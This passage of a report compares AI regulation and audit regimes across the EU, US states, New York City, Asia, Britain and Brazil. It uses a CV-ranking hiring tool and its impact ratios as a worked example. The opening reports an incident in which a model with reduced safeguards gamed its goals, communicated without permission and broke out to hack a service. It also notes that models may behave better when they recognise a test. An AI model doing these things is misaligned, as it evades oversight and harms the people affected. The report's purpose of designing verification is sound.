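OpenAI's report of 26 August 2026 on the Hugging Face incident offers an example. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI acknowledged that its model, running with reduced safeguards, had shown four kinds of misaligned behaviour, including gaming its goals and communicating without permission. A reader might conclude that the normal safeguards would have prevented the attack. To test that conclusion, an outside checker would need several things:

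| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What exactly was running? | The model version, its instructions and tools, and a record of which safeguards were off |
| What did it do? | Complete logs of its actions and network traffic, compared with Hugging Face's own logs |
| Would the safeguards have stopped it? | Repeated runs of the same tasks in a sealed network, with the safeguards on and off |
| When did staff notice a problem? | Internal alerts and messages, and the decision to continue training |

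The last row matters because, according to the same commentary, safety experts found that the team had seen unusual communications in May and let training continue. An evaluator with access only to the model could not confirm or refute this, but the AI Office can demand the relevant documents.

The checker needs to repeat the tasks many times. If the model never breaks out in 300 independent runs with the safeguards on, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the breakout rate is still about 1% (roughly 3 ÷ 300). At that rate, a company running 10,000 similar sessions would see about 100 breakouts. The model might also behave better if it recognised the test, so the checker should make the environment as realistic as safety allows and look in the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test.

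### California and New York

Two US states have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models, and both laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of SB 53.

| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
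|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue | Above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| What the developer publishes | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Its safety framework, and a report with each new model | Its safety framework |
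| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Independent checks | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | No compulsory audit; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | No compulsory audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
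| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Legislators removed yearly audits from both state laws before passing them. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required the audits from 2030, and a draft of New York's RAISE Act would have required an independent audit every year. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly audits. As passed, SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require anyone independent to confirm that they follow those frameworks.

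SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. The state can therefore penalise a developer that publishes a strict framework and ignores it. A developer with a vague framework is less likely to be penalised, because its statements are harder to disprove.

SB 53 is clearer than the EU's Act about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. But SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack like the one on Hugging Face would probably have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer to get around controls and showing a materially greater catastrophic risk. The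 Code requires companies to report a serious cyberattack by a model within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

Illinois also has an AI safety law. 虎嗅网 says the law expressly covers development and, in its account of US state laws, mentions yearly third-party audits. California's SB 53 doesn't require such audits, so evidence a developer prepares for California may not satisfy Illinois.

### Federal bills

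Members of Congress mainly disagree about who should test advanced models and whether a federal law should replace the states' rules. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model, and the department would help arrange independent evaluations. The government would then see evidence about a model before its release, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code guarantees.

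In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to prepare for SB 53 and the RAISE Act unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

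Any bill that the current Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may take a different view of both disputes, because the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. They won partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to the voter surveys that Uuk mentions.

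## Bias audits and impact assessments in US states and cities

The CV vendor also sells its tool to employers in New York City, which has required independent bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. The city's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial systems. Colorado regulates automated decisions mainly by requiring explanations to the people affected, and California by requiring companies to write their own risk assessments.

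### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies, not to the software's makers, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the employer's duties. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for instance for a disabled applicant. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

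The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" the employer's own judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that rejects everyone the CV-ranking tool places below 20th is therefore covered. Another employer could use the same tool, treat the rank as one of several equally important factors, and fall outside the law. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

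### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

The auditor compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the three required measures:

- The **selection rate** is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward.
- The **scoring rate**, for tools that give scores, is the share of a group's applicants who score above the median of the whole sample.
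- The **impact ratio** is a group's selection or scoring rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

For the uncorrected version of the CV-ranking tool, the calculation looks like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Shortlisted | 600 | 360 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 22.5% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 22.5 ÷ 30 = **0.75** |

The choice of rate can change the result. Suppose 1,060 of the men and 740 of the women score above the median. Their scoring rates are 53% and 46.25%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.87. The tool looks better by scoring rate than by selection rate because the gap between men and women is wider near the top of the ranking, where employers choose their shortlists. An auditor who reports a scoring rate should therefore also report the selection rate at the employer's actual cut-off.

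### The four-fifths rule

Under long-standing US federal guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". A hiring practice has adverse impact if it disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The CV-ranking tool's ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

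A low ratio can also arise by chance, especially in a small sample. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a result as adverse impact only if it also passes a test of statistical significance. The test divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error, using the overall selection rate of 26.7% (960 of 3,600):

0.075 ÷ √(0.267 × 0.733 × (1/2,000 + 1/1,600)) ≈ 5.1

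Anything above 1.96 counts as significant, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the vendor's result.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish the ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Lawmakers relied on publicity, expecting applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to look for fairer ones. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published ratio in a lawsuit. Publishing a bad result therefore carries a legal risk that an employer avoids by staying silent.

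### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not measure whether a tool selects qualified people. The vendor could raise its ratio to 0.80 by shortlisting 24 more women, even if none of them could do the job, and the tool would still fail to shortlist one in five qualified women. The required audit also does not cover age or disability. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in the vendor's test set means fewer than 72 people.

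Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 bias audits they could find between July 2023 and November 2024, and 83% of them reported that some of this information was missing. To show how much this could matter, they calculated the highest and lowest possible impact ratios if everyone with missing information belonged to one group. Suppose another 400 people applied through the CV-ranking tool without stating their sex. If all 400 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 360 ÷ 2,000, or 18%, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool had shortlisted all 400 women, the ratio would be 1.27.

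By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Combining data from several employers, which New York City allows, can hide adverse impact in individual positions. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a vendor whose software assesses people through online games. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.80 threshold commonly used to flag adverse impact. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received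 about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

The applications dated from 2018 to 2022, came from many countries, and mostly lacked information on race, so the percentages are weak evidence about hiring in New York today. But the weakness of pooled data comes from arithmetic, so it applies to any vendor with many customers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, a distinction the city's guidance does not address.

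They also found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions received a negative recommendation for every one, more than chance would produce. A bias audit compares groups, so it would not reveal that the same individuals kept failing at one employer after another.

### How many employers publish an audit

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large search for evidence that employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for bias audits and candidate notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They searched as a job seeker would but did not submit applications. After checks and follow-up emails, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, with 11 employers publishing both.

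The other 373 employers without an audit report had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Others may have had an audit done but put it where nobody could find it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty about how many employers should have complied, which outsiders cannot resolve.

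The sample favoured professional jobs, because it came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old. But publication was still rare a year later, when Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They also found 2024 versions of just 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year if a tool is still in use.

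Published results may make the tools look better than they are. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the Cornell search began, and some auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their larger set of audits, but each audit contains many ratios, so most individual results can still be favourable. None of the low ratios came from a simple comparison of men and women, so the CV-ranking tool's 0.75 would be unusual.

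### What auditors say about their work

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Auditors commonly had difficulty getting data. The law requires the employer to obtain an audit, but the vendor usually holds the data and may refuse to share it, citing confidentiality. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick data "that would give stellar results". The interviewee would not do this, but saw little in the city's guidance to prevent it.

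The interviewees also disagreed about independence. Some thought an auditor should never advise a client on how to fix a tool, while others sold such advice alongside the audit. For a few early audits, employers used another department of their company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

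About 16% of the published reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined used "test data" instead of records from employers' real use of the tool, which the city permits if there are too few real records. Some auditors used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how a tool treats anyone. The CV vendor's 3,600 applications would also count as test data unless they came from employers' use of the tool. They would be far better evidence than random scores, but an employer should say in its summary where they came from.

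The Ada Lovelace Institute, where two of the interview researchers worked, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. The evidence supports the criticism of the audits better than any conclusion about whether hiring became fairer. The law's effect on applicants is unknown because nobody has good figures for discrimination by these tools before and after the law.

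### How the city has enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, and phoned the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

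The Comptroller also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as auditors' independence and the data they used. Non-compliance could be greater than this suggests, because all 32 companies had published something and the review could not count employers that ignored the law altogether.

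The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, check annual audits and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

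Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. It is unclear whether these changes have led to more cases under Local Law 144. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks.

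An employer might still decide that risking fines is cheaper than publishing its ratios. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost more. The fines could be higher if the city counts each applicant or job advertisement as a separate violation, which the law leaves open.

### Colorado's replacement law

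Colorado took a much broader approach in 2024 with SB 24-205. The law would have required makers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and most users to carry out yearly impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports.

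The new law concerns technology that uses personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report, describes what a company using such technology must do:

1. Tell people before it uses the technology for an important decision about them.
2. If the decision goes against them, explain it in plain language within 30 days, including the part the technology played.
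3. Tell them how to get more information and request a "meaningful human review".
4. Correct inaccurate personal data used in the decision if they ask.
5. Keep records.

Developers must give their customers information on intended uses, known limitations, types of training data and appropriate use. If the CV vendor began selling in Colorado, its customers would also need logs detailed enough to explain why a person was rejected, because a score alone would hardly count as a plain-language explanation.

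The reported duties do not include the yearly impact assessment. CPI's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is true for individuals, who gain an explanation and a review. But the reported duties do not include comparing how often the tool shortlists women and men, and an explanation to one rejected woman will not show whether the rates differ.

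The law applies when the technology "materially influences" a decision. On 11 August 2026, the state's attorney general published draft rules to clarify this phrase, asking for comment on a lower and a higher threshold, and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. Ranking and scoring are among the listed kinds of influence, so an employer using the CV-ranking tool would probably be covered.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a company gets 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. People can still sue under the state's anti-discrimination law, and the court divides responsibility between the developer and the customer according to fault. As 葉 notes, the developer is liable only if the customer used the technology as intended, which gives the developer another reason to define the tool's purpose precisely.

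The start date for enforcement is uncertain. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was suspended as of early October and that companies cannot assume the suspension will continue after 1 January.

### California's risk assessments

California regulates automated decisions through its consumer privacy law, which also protects job applicants and applies to businesses whose revenue or data use exceeds certain thresholds. The duties fall mainly on the employer, but its software vendor may have to help. The duty to assess risks starts on 1 January 2026, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), a notice from the state's privacy agency.

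In California, a business must carry out a risk assessment before starting certain risky uses of personal data, including automated hiring decisions. For uses that began before 2026, it has until 31 December 2027, according to Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations* (2025). The business describes why it needs the data, the benefits, the possible harm to people and its safeguards. It must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

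By 1 April 2028 the business must send the agency a summary of its assessments for 2026 and 2027, with a formal statement that it completed them. After that, it must send a summary every year. The agency can ask for a full assessment, but the public doesn't see it.

From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must also respond to requests for information about it and requests to opt out, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *CPPA Board Approves New Rules on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The final rules are narrower than earlier drafts and cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For example, they cover an employer that automatically rejects every applicant its software ranks below 20th place. They don't cover an employer whose recruiters understand the ranking, consider other information and have the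 authority to decide differently.

A covered employer can refuse to let people opt out of a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer should have a bias test to support this exception. If the test showed an impact ratio of 0.75, the employer would need a good explanation.

The independent audits that California requires cover cybersecurity. The first certificates are due between April 2028 and April 2030, depending on the company's revenue. Illinois requires audits of large AI developers. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe lighter duties for Illinois employers that use AI in hiring, who must notify people and avoid discrimination.

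### Federal pressure

The federal government could weaken these rules by overriding them or by abandoning the discrimination law behind them. A federal bill to override state AI laws was stuck in committee in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026). Employers still have to follow the rules in New York City and California, despite President Trump's order to challenge such laws in court. Whether a federal override would cover these rules would depend on its wording, because California's are part of a privacy law and New York's are city law.

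The Trump administration has also turned against disparate impact, the legal theory that treats a practice as discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent. It targeted the theory in a 2025 executive order. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the federal government argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcing the theory contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

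An employer with an impact ratio of 0.75 may now be less likely to face action from federal agencies. It must still publish the ratio if Local Law 144 covers its tool, because the city's rules contain their own formula. Applicants can also still bring disparate-impact claims, because Congress added them to Title VII in 1991 and an order or memo cannot change the statute.

### Comparing the three as audit tasks

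| | New York City | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a hiring tool is covered | It outweighs every other criterion, decides alone or overrules other conclusions | It materially influences the decision | It replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Who assesses | An independent auditor | The employer, when it explains or reviews a decision | The employer |
| Against what | Impact ratios by sex and race or ethnicity, with no pass mark | Duties to notify, explain, correct data and offer human review | Benefits weighed against risks to people |
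| How often | Every year | After each adverse decision | Before a new use, then at least every three years |
| Who sees the result | The public, in summary | The person affected | The state agency, in summary |

The first row can determine whether the rest of the work is done at all. Under the EU's AI Act, the CV-ranking tool is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. In New York and California, an employer may avoid the rules by giving its recruiters a larger role, so an auditor should check how recruiters use the ranking in practice. If the logs show that they almost never depart from it, the employer's claim that the ranking is one factor among several is hard to believe.

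Access to the same ratio of 0.75 would differ by place. In New York, a job seeker could read it on the employer's website. In California, it might appear in a risk assessment that only the agency can demand, though the employer would not have to calculate it in that form. In Colorado, a rejected applicant would learn how the tool affected her own application but would probably have to sue to find out how it treated other women.

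## Requirements in Asia, Britain and Brazil, and reuse of evidence

A vendor that has compiled full compliance documentation for the EU will want to reuse it in other markets. South Korea and Vietnam have general AI laws that resemble the EU's. China regulates particular kinds of AI service, while Japan and Britain rely mostly on existing law and voluntary guidance. Brazil's proposed AI law is still a bill.

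### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that supplies its details took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the science ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly. *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen) describes three tracks of rules, which cover transparency, the safety of frontier models, and high-impact AI. A system can fall under both the frontier-safety and high-impact tracks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

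AI is "high-impact" if it may significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights in areas the Act lists. One of these areas is decisions about individuals, such as hiring and loan screening, so the CV-ranking tool is an obvious candidate. The company classifies its own system and can ask the ministry to confirm the classification. The vendor has good reason to ask, because under the ministry's guidance the classification also depends partly on whether a person takes part in the final decision. If recruiters actually review the tool's rankings, it might not be high-impact.

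If the tool is high-impact, the vendor must:

- draw up and run a risk management plan
- explain, as far as is technically possible, the tool's results, its main criteria and the data behind it
- protect users and arrange human supervision
- keep documents that prove it did these things, for five years

Korea's AI Framework Act has no conformity assessment or CE mark. It encourages companies to have high-impact AI certified and to assess its effect on fundamental rights, but it requires neither. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists what such an assessment should include under the draft decree: the people whose rights the AI may affect, the rights concerned, and the extent of the social and economic impact. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment covers similar topics, plus the period of use and human oversight.

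The duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that uses the tool only to fill its own vacancies is probably just a "user" under the Act and so does not have these duties, whereas Article 26 of the EU AI Act imposes a list of duties on the same employer. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, November 2026) reported a lawyer's complaints that it was still unclear who had to do what, and that victims lacked a proper procedure for redress when an AI system acting by itself caused an accident.

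The maximum fine is KRW 30 million, or about €18,000 at 1,700 won to the euro. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) and Chambers show that it applies to only a few failures, such as not telling users about the AI, not appointing a required domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A vendor with a poor risk management plan would therefore face a fine only if it ignored an order to improve the plan. It should still check the rule on representatives early, because one of the thresholds is KRW 10 billion (roughly €6 million) in yearly revenue from AI services, and the vendor's turnover is twice that.

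Even these fines are on hold. The US International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least one year, ending no earlier than January 2027, during which the ministry will generally defer both fines and investigations unless AI causes serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. A critical article, IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, cites ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". That is a fair description of enforcement, but the duties already apply, and a customer can still ask for the documents. Deferring investigations may matter more than deferring fines, because it leaves companies without examples of what the ministry considers good enough.

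### Vietnam

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. VGP's English translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sets out three risk classes for AI systems. High-risk systems can cause significant harm to people's lives, health or rights, or to national interests. Medium-risk systems can mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems are low-risk.

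In Vietnam, the provider classifies its system by risk before putting it into use. For a medium-risk or high-risk system, it must prepare a dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal. The notification does not need the ministry's approval. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), the portal is meant to issue an identification code automatically, but it had not opened by June 2026.

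High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment before anyone puts them into service. The prime minister's list, in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covers 46 systems and specifies whether the provider may assess each one itself or must obtain outside certification. The choices differ sharply from the EU's. A provider may assess its own software for flying an aircraft through an emergency without the pilot, but needs outside certification for software that stops someone's benefits on suspicion of fraud without an independent check first.

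The 46 systems belong to six sectors: education, ethnic affairs and religion, healthcare, banking, judicial proceedings and transport. None is a recruitment tool. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins says in *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) that only listed systems are subject to the high-risk duties. The CV-ranking tool, which is high-risk in the EU, is therefore not high-risk in Vietnam. It is probably low-risk, since recruiters know they are using AI and applicants never interact with it. If the vendor added a chatbot for applicants, the tool could become medium-risk.

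Even for a low-risk tool, the vendor must answer the authorities' questions if there are signs that the tool broke the law or harmed someone's rights. Serious incidents must be reported for tools in every risk class, with a preliminary report due within 72 hours for urgent incidents and within five working days for others.

Listed systems already running before 15 August 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The AI law leaves administrative penalties to the government. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) reports a decree that caps fines on organisations in the digital technology industry at VND 200 million, about €6,700 at 30,000 dong to the euro. The decree applies from 22 December 2026, but it is unclear whether it covers breaches of the AI law.

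Compensation could cost a company far more. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the victim even if everyone followed the rules, and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. The only exceptions are damage caused entirely by the victim's intentional fault, and emergencies or events beyond anyone's control. The EU's AI Act has no such rule.

### China

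China has no single AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, oversees several sets of rules for services that reach the public. The regulator, not the company, defines which services need extra checks, based on whether they could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

Rules in force since March 2022 require the operator of such a service to file details of its recommendation algorithms, including ranking algorithms, within ten working days of starting the service. The generative AI rules of August 2023 also require a provider to carry out a security assessment, which in practice it submits to the regulator before the public can use the product. The regulator can ask for changes and test the model itself, so this second filing works much like a licence.

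Unlike the EU, China gives assessors numerical thresholds. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, lists 31 types of risk, including discrimination, and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A vendor knows exactly what score it needs, but a model could pass comfortably even if most of its unacceptable answers concerned one group of people. The test also examines only what a model writes, so it would not reveal the gap between men and women in the CV-ranking tool's shortlists.

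Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a notice that people can see or hear and a marker in the file's metadata.

The CV-ranking tool may need neither filing if employers use it internally and the public cannot access it. China's data protection law still applies, and it requires an impact assessment before anyone uses personal data for automated decisions. The company must keep the assessment report for at least three years. Serious breaches can bring fines of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

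### Japan and Britain

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no risk classes and no fines. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. Ministries publish guidelines with checklists that companies can use to assess themselves. The vendor would file nothing in Japan. If its tool ranked women lower, the legal risk would come from employment and data protection law.

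Under the approach Britain set out in a 2023 white paper, existing regulators apply five general principles, such as fairness and transparency, within their own fields. For a recruitment tool, the main regulators are the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The employer will usually need a data protection impact assessment. It must consult the ICO before using the tool only if it cannot reduce a high risk that the assessment identified. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

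A regulator can audit AI tools in detail without an AI law. In November 2024 the ICO published the results of its audits of AI recruitment tool suppliers, with almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, which the ICO considered too inaccurate for monitoring bias. However, the audits were voluntary, so a company that wanted to conceal problems could have refused.

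The government also wants a larger market for independent checks, but the measures in its September 2025 roadmap do not oblige companies to commission audits. The roadmap set out plans for a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an £11 million innovation fund, with professional certification or registration as a possible later step. The government held off accrediting assurance firms because there were too few agreed standards to accredit them against.

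### Brazil and the Council of Europe

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. If the Chamber amends the bill, it returns to the Senate, so the details may still change. In the Senate's text, recruitment is a high-risk use. The company classifies its own system, though an authority can reclassify it. High-risk systems need an algorithmic impact assessment, and the company must publish the assessment's conclusions. Fines can reach R$50 million per violation or 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil.

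The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds states, not companies. Each state must have AI risks to human rights assessed and provide for oversight, but it can choose how to deal with private companies. The accompanying assessment method, HUDERIA, is optional. An assessor using it analyses the context, consults the people affected, rates the impact on their rights and plans how to reduce it. The vendor could use the consultation step to strengthen its Article 9 file, but no authority would require the result.

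### When an authority sees the evidence

| | Who classifies | Who assesses | What the company files | When an authority sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The company, with the option of asking the ministry | The company | Nothing routinely | When it investigates |
| Vietnam | The provider, using the prime minister's list | The provider, or an outside body for some listed systems | Notification of medium-risk and high-risk systems | Before use; for low-risk systems, after a complaint or incident |
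| China | The regulator, by type of service | The company, then the regulator for public generative AI | A security assessment and details of algorithms | Before a public generative AI service opens; soon after launch for other algorithms |
| Japan | Nobody | The company, if it wishes | Nothing | After a problem |
| Britain | Nobody under a general AI law | The company; regulators can audit | A data protection assessment, if a high risk remains | Usually after a complaint or during an audit |
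| Brazil (Senate text) | The company, subject to reclassification | The company | Published conclusions of the impact assessment | On publication, or when it investigates |

VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Vietnam's draft law drew on EU and South Korean models for its safeguards and resembled Japan's approach to promoting the industry. Under these laws, companies mostly classify and assess their own systems. The EU, South Korea, Vietnam and China all now require some form of labelling for AI-generated content.

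The largest difference is when regulators review a system. China's regulator can stop a public chatbot before anyone uses it. Vietnam's ministry is notified of riskier systems beforehand, but its approval is not required. In the EU, the vendor of a hiring tool registers it before the first sale, though an inspector may not open the technical file for years. Early review can prevent harm, but the reviewer sees only test results. Waiting provides evidence of how employers use the tool, but some applicants have lost interviews by then.

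Jurisdictions also differ on whether adding a human reviewer changes a system's risk class. Many entries on Vietnam's list apply only if the system acts without a person's approval, so adding a reviewer can take a system out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a reviewer doesn't take a ranking tool out of that class. An auditor therefore has to check what the reviewer does in practice, as in New York City.

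### What the vendor can reuse

"High-risk" and "high-impact" are distinct legal labels, each with its own criteria and consequences. The same CV-ranking tool is high-risk in the EU, possibly high-impact in South Korea and probably low-risk in Vietnam. Conversely, Vietnam's list includes software that provides self-study material from uncontrolled sources on a large scale, which the EU's list probably doesn't cover unless the software also evaluates learners.

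The legal consequences differ even when two labels apply to the same product. In the EU, a high-risk label requires a signed declaration of conformity, and in Vietnam it creates a duty to compensate victims regardless of fault. South Korea's high-impact label does neither. The phrase "high-risk compliant" in a vendor's Korean brochure therefore has no meaning under Korean law.

Measurements are easier to reuse across countries than legal conclusions. If the vendor's test recorded the tool's version, the shortlist cut-off and the number of people in each group, another assessor can use those figures whatever label local law applies. However, the 3,600 applications provide little evidence of how the tool processes CVs in Korean or Vietnamese, so the vendor can reuse the method but needs new applications in those languages.

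In principle, Vietnam makes it easier to reuse evidence. Its decree accepts equivalent international documentation, and a data protection assessment can replace the classification dossier or form part of it. This helps mainly with medium-risk and high-risk systems. The law also encourages recognition of foreign conformity assessments but does not oblige officials to accept them.

The table assumes that the tool is high-impact in South Korea and low-risk in Vietnam, and that New York City's law covers the employer's use of it.

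| Part of the EU file | South Korea | Vietnam | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
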